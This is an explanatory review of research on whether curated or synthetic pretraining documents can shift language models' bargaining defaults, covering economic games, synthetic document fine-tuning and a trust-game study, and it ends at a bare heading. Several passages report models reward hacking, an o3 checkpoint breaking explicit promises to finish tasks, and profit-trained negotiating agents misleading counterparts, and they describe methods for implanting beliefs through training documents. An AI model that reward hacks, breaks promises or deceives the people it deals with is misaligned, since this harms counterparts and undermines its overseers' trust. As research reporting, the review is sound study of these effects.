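# Shifting language models' bargaining defaults through curated or synthetic pretraining documents

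## What a bargaining default is and where documents enter training

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People now use such models as agents, and some of those agents negotiate prices. The person setting one up will usually say what to buy or sell and what the price limit is, but often not what price to open with, how fast to concede or what share of the gain to settle for. A model's bargaining default is how it concedes and divides the gain from a deal when its instructions do not say how to bargain.

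Defaults come from training, and most of training consists of documents, so changing those documents might change how a model bargains when nobody tells it how. A developer could remove negotiation text from the training data, repeat more of it, or have another model write new documents. No published experiment appears to have tried any of these and then measured how the model divides a gain. There are experiments on related behaviour, but how much they imply about bargaining depends on what exactly a default consists of.

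### Split and concession rate

If a buyer values a good at 100 and a seller's cost is 60, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The 100 and 60 are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, call the range between these values the zone of possible agreement. Its width, here 40, is the surplus, the total gain from the deal that the buyer and seller divide.

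The price settles the split, meaning the share of the surplus that each party gets. At 80 each side gains 20, an even split. At 74 the buyer gains 26 and the seller 14, so the buyer has 65%. The even split also has some theory behind it. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard benchmark in game theory, picks the price at which the product of the two gains is largest, and 20 × 20 beats 26 × 14. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measure models against that midpoint and divide the deviation by the surplus, which puts a bag of rice and a far dearer good on one scale. A price of 74 comes out at −0.15. (With both limits in plain view, the five models they tested left the buyer with between 50% and 56%.)

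It is also easy to include a bargaining instruction in a prompt by accident. Their prompts describe the buyer of the rice as a budget-conscious shopper who wants a good deal but will pay a bit for convenience. This description faintly hints at how to bargain, so a strict measurement of a default would leave it out.

The other half of a default is the concession rate, which is how far a party moves towards the other side per round, as a share of the distance between its opening offer and its reservation value. Suppose the seller asks 95, then 91, then 88, and its opening ask is 35 above its cost. The first step gives up 4/35 of that distance, or 11.4%, and the second gives up 3/35, or 8.6%. Dividing by the distance rather than by the price shows how much of its room to concede the seller has used. The first step lowers the price by only about 4% but uses more than a tenth of that room.

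Engineers who build negotiating software often set the pace of concession with a formula. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) uses t^(1/β), where t is the fraction of the available rounds already gone and the result is the fraction of the distance conceded. If the seller above is halfway to the deadline and its end point is its cost, a β of 0.5 means it has conceded a quarter of the distance and asks 86.25. It asks 77.50 if β is 1 and about 70.25 if β is 2. A language model without such a formula has no β to look up, so researchers have to infer the pace from transcripts. An average can mislead them, because a seller that lowers its price slightly every round may have the same average as one that repeats its price four times and then makes a large cut. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) therefore also counts the share of turns on which an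 agent refuses to move, and records how far the opening offer is from the midpoint of the zone (15, for a seller who opens at 95).

### Four games

Real bargaining mixes generosity, caution and suspicion. Economists have long used small games to separate them, and researchers now give the same games to language models.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The divider does not have to share, so the split depends only on that player's own view of a proper division.

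The ultimatum game adds a veto: the other player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. People typically offer 40–50% of the sum, according to *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013), and responders reject nearly every offer well below 20%. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared both games and found that the most common offer fell from half to zero without the veto, as Cooper and Kagel (2013) recount in *Other-Regarding Preferences*. Much of the generosity therefore came from fear of refusal, so an even offer from a model in the ultimatum game does not establish a preference for even splits. The responder's decisions are more informative because they show the smallest share a player will accept, even though any positive amount is better than nothing.

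The trust game comes from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). In the version that *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) gives to models, the model starts with $10 and sends some of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return part. If the model sends $4 and gets $5 back, it ends with $11 and the other player with $7. The amount sent depends partly on what the sender expects the other player to do. In one human experiment that Cooper and Kagel describe, senders gave $5.97 on average when a return was possible and $3.63 when it was not, so about three-fifths of what looked like trust was willingness to give. Trust-game results are relevant to bargaining defaults because a seller that expects to be cheated has reason to open higher and yield less, but the game does not measure a concession rate.

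That requires alternating offers, the game Rubinstein (1982) analysed in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and whoever receives a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and keeps bargaining. Players lose something by delaying. Güth and Kocher point out that early models of this kind predict immediate agreement, even though people had often observed gradual concession and wanted to explain it. Preferences about the split also affect play in this game. In one set of experiments in Cooper and Kagel's survey, 81% of the counter-proposals that followed a rejection would have given the player making them less money than the offer just refused. Someone watching only the pace of concession might mistake such rejections for toughness.

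### Where documents enter

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict general text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that also trains on documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses this stage for synthetic documents that discuss how the model ought to behave. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet act as an assistant.

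In post-training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both can train negotiation directly. Bergemann and colleagues, for example, had models imitate simulated negotiations and then practise against a fixed opponent. This kind of training is the natural alternative to using documents to shift bargaining defaults.

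Filtering removes documents of a given kind, such as haggling manuals or transcripts of sales calls. Upweighting raises their share of the training data, most simply by repeating them. Both act on existing text and belong in pretraining or midtraining. Filtering is harder to test because researchers can't withhold a document from a model that has already learned from it, so a clean experiment requires training a new model from scratch. Upweighting can only amplify what people have written, and they have written far more about human hagglers than about software that bargains.

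Synthetic generation avoids that limit. The usual technique is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which further trains a model on model-written articles, reports or stories that describe a fact, a value or a behaviour. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a full recipe. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the desired claim is true. For bargaining, this might be a world in which AI sales agents routinely open far above cost and give up a twentieth of their bargaining room per round. A language model then proposes types of document (a news story, a textbook chapter, an academic paper), proposes ideas within each type, writes the documents, and criticises and revises them. Training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining.

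Their main runs used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every implanted fact. The false fact typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. With the number of documents fixed, using a wider range of prompts to write them made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but a great deal when a task only touched on it. Negotiation is a task that only touches on the fact, because buyers don't open by asking sellers for their views on concession rates. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents hardly mattered, and realism mattered much less than consistency and plain restatement of the claim.

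SDF can come before or after post-training, and results from one position can't be assumed to hold for the other. Slocum and colleagues applied it to a finished assistant, so no later training could undo the change. If a developer puts the documents into midtraining instead, SFT and RL come afterwards and could undo it.

### Why a description could change behaviour

Training on an article about slow-conceding agents may not make a model concede slowly, because the article may contain no offers to imitate. It describes how someone behaves, whereas a demonstration is a transcript of the behaviour itself, such as offers of 95, then 91, then 88, with the talk in between. Ordinary web text about negotiation has plenty of both descriptions and demonstrations, so filtering or upweighting it will usually change the amounts of both together. Synthetic documents let an experimenter vary each separately.

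Descriptions alone may change a model's behavior through out-of-context learning, in which a model applies statements from its training to later situations that do not mention them. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers, but a fine-tuned model asked a question as Pangolin could reply in German, even though the prompt did not mention the language. This failed completely when the training set only repeated each description in the same words. It worked once the researchers added paraphrases, up to 300 per description, and larger models did better.

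When descriptions and demonstrations disagree, the descriptions can still have a small effect. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, trained a small chat model on conversations in which the assistant refuses medical questions, and added separate statements that it should answer questions about certain body parts absent from those conversations. The statements raised the log-odds of answering by 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and turns a 1% chance into a little under 2% (Meinke and Evans put it at 3%, and still think it too weak to matter much in practice). The same shift might matter more in bargaining, because a model's default split seems less firmly fixed than a refusal that training has already pushed to 99%. If the model makes a choice half the time, the shift would take it to 64%, though whether effects carry over that neatly is a guess.

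Larger amounts of text have shifted behaviour that nobody had trained in the opposite direction. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents, of 92 million and 150 million tokens, about whether Anthropic's model Claude reward hacks, meaning that it earns high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. The documents discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. In one base model, documents describing a Claude that reward hacks raised the rate of the behaviour from 4.1% to 7.2%, and documents describing a Claude that never does lowered it to 2.9%. Another model showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues could not say why. The design would carry over to bargaining almost unchanged, with the documents instead describing how AI agents divide a surplus.

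Training a model to behave a certain way can also change how it describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts work in which models trained only to make risky choices later described themselves as risky. A model trained on transcripts of tough negotiation may therefore learn to describe itself as a tough negotiator as well as bargain like one.

### Durability, side effects and cost

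Shifting a default in a laboratory is of little use unless the change survives both later training and negotiation, where the other party pushes back every round. SDF has held up fairly well against pushback on facts. The models of Slocum and colleagues mostly kept their implanted beliefs through a four-turn debate with a model arguing against them, while models that had the same facts only from a prompt often gave way. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found the same weakness even after training a model specifically to absorb facts from its prompt. These results may not carry over to concession habits, though, because defending a factual claim in a debate is different from holding to a price.

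Side effects are any other changes in the model that accompany a change in the split. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions, unless the researchers tagged the synthetic documents and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Hu and colleagues saw a loss of general ability, including fewer correct Python programs. Direct training on negotiation has its own problems, including dishonesty. The agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained to seek profit struck better deals and misled their counterparts more.

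The methods differ in cost by orders of magnitude. Slocum and colleagues spent about $80 generating 20 million tokens of synthetic documents with one small commercial model, and estimated the cost at $16 with a cheaper one. Neither figure includes training. A filtering experiment that starts from scratch includes the cost of pretraining. Reinforcement learning on negotiation needs an opponent for every practice round, and when that opponent is a commercial frontier model, its developer charges for each round.

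## How models split and concede now, and how much of it comes from pretraining

Rewriting the pretraining data will do little to shift a model's bargaining defaults if those defaults come entirely from post-training. Almost all published measurements come from finished assistants, which have been through both pretraining and post-training, so working out which stage produced a default takes some inference.

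### Dividing a sum

Most models give away half when no bargaining is involved. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found this in the dictator game, using eight models from eight developers, ten neutral wordings of the request and ten repetitions of each. People give about 28% on average, according to a meta-study the paper cites (Engel, 2011). When models departed from half, they mostly gave more, and Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Only Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards keeping the money.

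These splits are sensitive to the prompt. Einwiller and colleagues varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. A long prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. Grok's prompt did too, but Claude's had almost no effect. Gemini also gave away much more when the currency was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to half throughout. To attribute a shift of a few percentage points to pretraining documents, an experimenter would first have to average over many wordings, at least for a model like Gemini.

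Changing a single word in the prompt can affect how much a model gives away more than any of the factors above. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 100 units to divide. Under a neutral prompt it gave away 46.4%, close to the 49.1% it gave when the prompt described the decision-maker as generous. When the prompt described the decision-maker as selfish, it gave away 22.1%.

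### Bargaining over a price

Models split the surplus evenly much less reliably once they haggle. In *LLM Rationalis?*, four small OpenAI models each negotiated 100 times with a copy of themselves over a house. The seller's reservation value was $225,000, the buyer's was $235,000, and both knew the asking price of $240,000. Human pairs given the same task settled at a median of $230,000, an even split. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the whole surplus. o4-mini settled at $226,300 (87% to the buyer) and GPT-4.1 nano at $228,500 (65%). The results were nearly the same when the models could exchange only numbers.

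The lopsided prices these models agree to may reflect poor bargaining rather than a preference for splits that favor the buyer. Several of them, playing the seller, disclosed their reservation value early, against their instructions, and a buyer who knows the seller's floor has little reason to pay more. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models with both sides' limits visible, the splits were close to even. Documents that describe a fair division would therefore not necessarily correct the lopsided prices.

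The same experiment varied each side's time pressure and alternatives to a deal, in six combinations. These hardly affected the price, though they should matter a great deal to a negotiator. When the prompt described the property and its neighbours, GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 in all six cases and GPT-4.1 nano at $233,800 or more. Including the description made a bigger difference. GPT-4.1 mini settled between $230,000 and $233,800 with it and at $225,000 without it, so leaving it out cut the seller's share from at least half to nothing.

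For the pace of concession, *LLM Rationalis?* fits an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b·tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the centre of the curve, b is half the total movement, c sets when the movement happens and a sets how abrupt it is. The offers move fastest over a stretch of about 1.32/|a| turns. The index of rigidity is 1 minus that stretch's share of the total number of turns. A party with an index near 1 concedes only in one short burst, while a party with an index near 0 concedes throughout. As buyers, people scored 0.64, GPT-4.1 mini 0.008 and the other three models between 0.11 and 0.39. As sellers, people scored 0.72 and the models 0.56 to 0.74. The settlement prices are firmer evidence than the index, because a curve with four free parameters can fit five or six turns in many ways.

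Newer models also concede quickly when they can't consult their user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran seven negotiation games with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The agent either had only a written description of its user's interests or could consult a simulated user during the negotiation. Agents that could consult a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for those that couldn't, and they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They also opened more aggressively, and their side's payout was 13.7% higher on average and 35.8% higher in the simplest price game. Claude Sonnet 5's payout barely changed (1.7%, which could be chance).

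Bargaining advice from a user is an instruction, so the payout gain that follows it doesn't show that the model's default changed. When Pan and colleagues tested a user who answered every question with "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared (−0.3%). The gain therefore seems to come from the user's guidance rather than from having a user present.

Standing instructions may do less than live guidance. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees, following instructions from a short interview. Agents told to bargain hard sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices the participants had set, and the remainder was not statistically significant. They paid no less when buying. The choice of model mattered more. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more as a seller than Claude Haiku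 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. When Opus represented both sides, a broken folding bike listed at $75 drew an offer of $55 and sold for $65, halfway between the two. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar resistance in a repeated ultimatum game. Proposers told to be greedy nearly always picked a strategy labelled greedy, but settled for only 60–64% of the pot on average, when Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70%. Some of the shortfall could come from responders who held out, since a rejected offer led to another round.

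### Developers, generations and reasoning

If defaults came straight from human writing, models from different developers should resemble each other, because their training text overlaps heavily. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found them about equally good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead. They differed much more in how often they cooperated in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Cooperation in these games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer's identity predicted it better than size or reasoning ability did.

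Cooperation also changed between model generations. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 56.8% (Gemini 3 Flash). Among OpenAI's, it fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) and 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano). Model size may explain much of OpenAI's decline, because the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. However, the frontier models played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

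The most useful result for bargaining may be that a model's cooperation elsewhere did not predict how much it demanded. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share simultaneously, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. Affonso concludes that cooperation and bargaining toughness are separate traits. If so, documents that make a model more cooperative could leave its split unchanged.

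A model's default split can also vary by game. Anthropic's models proposed to keep 50–60% for themselves in ultimatum games but demanded only 32–41% in the Nash demand game.

Models that reason at length before answering are often less generous. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials per game. In the public goods game, a player either keeps some money or puts it in a pot that is doubled and shared equally among four players.

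| Without and with reasoning | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% and 42.0% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3% and 29.7% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 48.8% and 27.6% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0% and 32.1% | 99% and 93% |

Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before deciding. Cooperation by the same model fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which is close to an instruction to defect.

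The pattern doesn't hold for every newer model. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking were within a percentage point of each other. Still, anyone measuring a default before and after document training should keep the reasoning setting fixed, since changing it can move the dictator split by 20 points.

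### Base models and aligned models

The most direct comparison of the two training stages is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026). They tested how well each model in 120 pairs predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Each pair consisted of a base model and the same developer's post-trained version, which they call the aligned model.

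The researchers give the model the rules, the person's role and everything that happened before the person's decision. They then record the probability it assigns to each possible next word, without having it generate text. If "accept" has a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, they divide 0.54 by the total of 0.90 and get a 60% chance of acceptance. The model whose probabilities correlate better with people's decisions wins the comparison.

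Base models won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. They won 75 to 4 in alternating-offers bargaining and 25 to 1 in price negotiation. To check whether the chat format had handicapped the aligned models, Shapira and colleagues compared the models with both receiving plain text and with both receiving the chat format. Base models still won about five to one in each case. Asking the models to be selfish, or to predict what a human would do, didn't close the gap either.

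The result reversed when there was no history to take into account. In the first round, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining and 39 to 33 in negotiation. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 and 56 to 1, respectively. Aligned models also won 57 to 14 on textbook one-shot games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. If post-training had simply damaged the aligned models, they should have done worse everywhere.

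In the one-shot games, the aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges more than the aligned models predicted. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they say favours behaviour that human raters approve of over the way people actually behave.

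None of this measures how a model bargains. A model might correctly predict that an insulted buyer will walk away, yet accept the same offer when it plays the buyer. The predicting models never made an offer, and their answers had no effect on the next round. The human players were also playing against language models, though nobody told them this in the bargaining and negotiation games.

The comparison can still show where some of the knowledge comes from, because a base model can only have learned from documents how people respond to a series of offers. Predicting a negotiator's behavior and acting as a negotiator are also more similar for a base model than for an assistant, because a base model plays a role by continuing the text. A base model used as a negotiator would probably retaliate more and be less polite than an assistant, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

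### Inherited or made by post-training

Several observations suggest that post-training produces models' bargaining defaults. Assistants divide money more evenly than people do, and their choices vary much less. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99% of Li and Shirado's dictator games. Cooperation also varies by developer and can change greatly from one model generation to the next. Post-training designed to change how models bargain can do so, as it did for the agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit.

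*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from a game designed for the study, so it could not have been in the models' training data. Three players trade coloured chips that each values differently. The 216 human players tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five for one. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations is one cause. But some of the models' offers would have lost them money, which may reflect arithmetic errors rather than generosity.

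None of this evidence can show whether a difference between two developers' models comes from pretraining or post-training, because developers differ in both. Affonso attributes cooperation mainly to post-training but grants that observational data cannot identify the cause. Yadav and colleagues also suspect that cooperative fine-tuning made their greedy proposers reluctant, but acknowledge that they had no base models to compare.

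Models' even splits could come from pretraining even though people are stingier, because models learn from what people write, and people probably write about fair shares more generously than they act. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) reports that larger GPT models recommended more equal splits, and suggests that larger models may be better at picking up examples of fair dealing in their training text. But those models had also been instruction-tuned, and larger models may learn more from that too.

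Selfish bargaining persists after post-training, which is better evidence for inheritance. Zhang and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and the selfish prompt, about 0.024% of the total. Copying these features' values from one condition into the other moved the amount given towards the level in the first condition. Under the generous prompt, copying only the features most associated with multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, out of a gap of 27 between the two prompts. They then took 655 features that together produced nearly all of the full set's effect, combined them into a single direction, and pushed the model along it under a neutral prompt. This raised the share the model sent in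 the trust game from 16.4% to 43.2%, while pushing the other way lowered it to 2.8%. Pushing also changed the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept.

An experiment on a finished assistant cannot show when these features formed, but the selfish ones more likely came from pretraining, since post-training rarely rewards selfishness. The result also qualifies Affonso's finding that cooperation and toughness are separate. The two vary independently between models, but within this model a single internal change shifted giving, trust and ultimatum offers together. This makes it more plausible that documents about generosity could change how a model splits a surplus when bargaining. Zhang and colleagues did not measure concession rates.

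So both readings are probably right in part: pretraining supplies a range of ways to bargain, and post-training makes some of them much more likely than others. Shapira and colleagues cite a formula that makes this precise for reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of a response x is proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

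where π₀(x) is its probability before this training, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the odds between two responses by a factor that depends only on their rewards, so a change that documents made to the odds beforehand carries through in full.

The documents' effect may be hard to see after post-training. Suppose a base model is equally likely to open with a tough offer or a mild one, and documents raise the odds of a tough offer from 1:1 to 3:1, or from 50% to 75%. If post-training then multiplies the odds of a mild offer by 20, the model opens with a tough offer 13% of the time with the documents and 4.8% without them. The documents still triple the odds, but they now raise the probability by about 8 percentage points instead of 25.

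On this account, documents should have the most visible effect where post-training exerts little pressure either way. Raters probably have views about fairness and politeness, which push towards an even split, but few can have a view on whether a seller should give up 5% or 15% of its room per round. The concession rate may therefore be easier to change with documents than the split, but that is a guess.

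## Documents about people's motives that changed what a model gives in trust games

Kumar and colleagues ran the published experiment closest to bargaining. They trained copies of a finished assistant on documents about why people use AI chatbots, then measured how much money each copy sent to other players. The documents were not about economic games, so the experiment tests whether descriptions of people's motives alone can change what a model does with money.

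### Matched documents

The method comes from work on a different problem. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one model on matching sets of synthetic documents that contradicted each other on one claim, then measured how differently the copies behaved. The claim was about what the automated grader in a model's training rewards. When the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time. The rate was 9% when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty.

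Højmark and colleagues put the claim in training documents rather than in the prompt. A capable model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise that it is being tested. In bargaining, a prompt that describes how people bargain also works as an instruction.

Kumar and colleagues compiled 1,675 scenarios from public reports by OpenAI and Anthropic on how people use chatbots. Each scenario has a domain, a role and a task, such as a product manager who drafts a strategy document. A language model checked whether someone in that role could plausibly do the same task with each of four motives: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), pursuing one's own legitimate goals (self-advancing) and getting the task done (task-instrumental). The check left 1,625 scenarios.

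For each document, the model Gemma 4 31B first wrote an outline with a blank for the person's purpose. It then wrote the document four times, once per motive, and revised each version. The four versions share a target length, names, a place and one of 30 genres, which range from newspaper articles to earnings calls. One set is about a product manager who, in one version, wants to make a product usable for people with severe motor impairments and, in the antisocial version, wants to deceive executives about the project and win a bigger budget. Each version also includes a statement that research has found its motive to be the main reason people use AI.

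In a pilot run where the generator invented names, one fictional person appeared in more than half of all documents, so Kumar and colleagues supplied the names themselves. They also dropped all four versions of a document if any one failed a quality check. That left 12,358 training documents per motive, averaging just under 900 words.

They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on each of the four corpora, and did this three times with different random seeds. Each run went through its corpus about three times (42.6 million tokens) and took 22 to 30 hours on one GPU. They repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

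### Beliefs, and how few documents it takes

The training changed the models' beliefs as intended. On questions about why people use AI, the antisocial model endorsed the antisocial answer 97.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The models' estimates of users' motives still differed when a system message told them they had just been trained on something false. The antisocial model also rated the world in general as less good and less safe than the original did.

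To see how much text this requires, Kumar and colleagues mixed antisocial documents into ordinary web text. When the documents made up 1% of the tokens, endorsement reached 64.4%, against 13.3% after web text alone. That 1% was about 130 documents, each used about three times in training. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to instil false facts. A claim about people's motives may be easier to instil than a false fact, or multiple-choice questions may be an easier test to pass.

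### Sending money

In the trust game, the model starts with $10, and the other player receives triple the amount the model sends. When the models had no information about the other player's past, the prosocial model sent more than the antisocial one to unfamiliar people and to AI users. The difference was smaller when the other player was an AI agent.

However, both trained models sent more than the original model. In the version of the game Kumar and colleagues used to compare their control models, the original sent $3.5, the antisocial model $4.1 and the prosocial model $5.5. In the main version, the original sent an unfamiliar person $1.54, and training on thousands of documents about people who use AI to exploit others raised that to $3.47 in the antisocial model.

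Højmark and colleagues saw something similar in an early checkpoint of o3, where both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its starting level. They suspect that both sets made honesty more salient. Documents about users' purposes may likewise make other people's interests more salient, whichever purpose they describe. This is a guess, but there is some evidence against the simplest alternative, that training on any documents raises the amount sent. Kumar and colleagues trained models in the same way on stories of good and bad luck, and those models sent $3.4 and $2.5, no more than the original.

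A gap between two copies of a model trained on different sets of documents shows that the content matters, but it doesn't show which way either set moved the model from its starting point. A developer who wants a tougher negotiator than its current one would also need to compare against the original model. The results were clearer for OLMo, where the original model sent $2.3 to a stranger, the prosocial model sent $3.4 and the antisocial model sent $1.1.

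Kumar and colleagues also showed the models a record of the other player's exchanges with earlier partners. In a generous record the player had returned a substantial amount each time, and in an exploitative one very little. In a further variation, a random device with the same record decided how much came back, and the rest still went to the other participant. These are the average amounts that the Qwen models sent after a record of ten exchanges:

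| Who decides the return, and the record | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| AI user, generous | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Device, generous | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

When the other player had exploited ten partners in a row, the prosocial model sent $4.3 and the original sent almost as much, so the prosocial training explains little of this apparent gullibility. Nearly all of the gap in that row comes from the antisocial model. After only three exploitative exchanges, both trained models sent nothing. The prosocial model therefore sent more when there was more evidence of exploitation, which makes little sense as a judgement about the other player.

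The antisocial model sends more than the original to a generous person and to either device, so it is not generally stingier. It withholds money from people with a bad record, and from AI users even when their record is good. Kumar and colleagues conclude that its distrust is specific to people, and to AI users above all. The model is not protecting its money when it sends $7.2 to a device with an exploitative record. That amount triples to $21.6, but the device returns little and most of the money ends up with another person. The antisocial OLMo model also sent more to the exploitative device than to a person with the same record ($3.5 and $1.5). However, the prosocial OLMo model sent that device even more ($6.5), so OLMo did not reproduce the reversal in the table's last row.

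The antisocial model sent an unfamiliar AI agent $5.29, much more than it sent an unfamiliar person. If the documents' effect also depended on the counterpart in bargaining, a seller with the same training might hold out against a human buyer but concede to a software agent.

### Giving with no hope of return

Kumar and colleagues used a dictator game from *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) to separate generosity from the expectation of repayment. The recipient still gets three times the amount sent, but can't return any of it. In that paper, GPT-4 sent $6.9 when the recipient could return money and $6.3 when it couldn't, so most of its apparent trust was generosity.

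The original Qwen3-32B gave nothing in this game. This is unusual, since most of the models Einwiller and colleagues tested gave away half of a plain sum, and the only one that gave less was also a Qwen model. After training, the prosocial model gave more to AI users on average than the antisocial one, so the documents seem to affect willingness to give as well as expectations.

The antisocial model's results varied a great deal between runs that used the same documents and differed only in random seed. Its average gift to an AI user was $0.87, with a standard error of $0.87. With three runs and no negative gifts, that can only happen if two runs gave nothing and the third gave about $2.60. For gifts to a person, the average was $3.02 and the standard error $2.29. Researchers running a bargaining experiment with three seeds per condition could easily mistake this variation for an effect,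 or miss a real one.

### Forecasts that do not predict behaviour

An experimenter can't reliably infer how a model will bargain from what it says it expects of others. In a separate call, Kumar and colleagues asked each model how much it expected back if it sent the full $10. The original model expected an unfamiliar AI user to return $10.60, a small profit, yet sent only $0.42. The antisocial model expected $7.04, a loss, but sent $3.01.

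The same mismatch appears in other results. When an AI user had a record of generosity, the two trained models made almost the same forecast ($14.9 and $15.2), but the prosocial model sent $8.6 and the antisocial model sent $3.7. With an unfamiliar person, the prosocial OLMo model expected slightly less back than the antisocial one ($12.6 and $13.2) but sent three times as much. In an exploratory survey of five frontier models, all named legitimate self-interest as the most common motive of AI users, yet they played the games quite differently.

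The separate calls may partly explain the mismatch, since a model choosing an amount could not see its own forecast. Asking for the forecast first might make the two agree, but it would also change the default under study. Testing whether documents have changed a model's split or concession rate therefore requires measuring its offers.

### Sharing a lake

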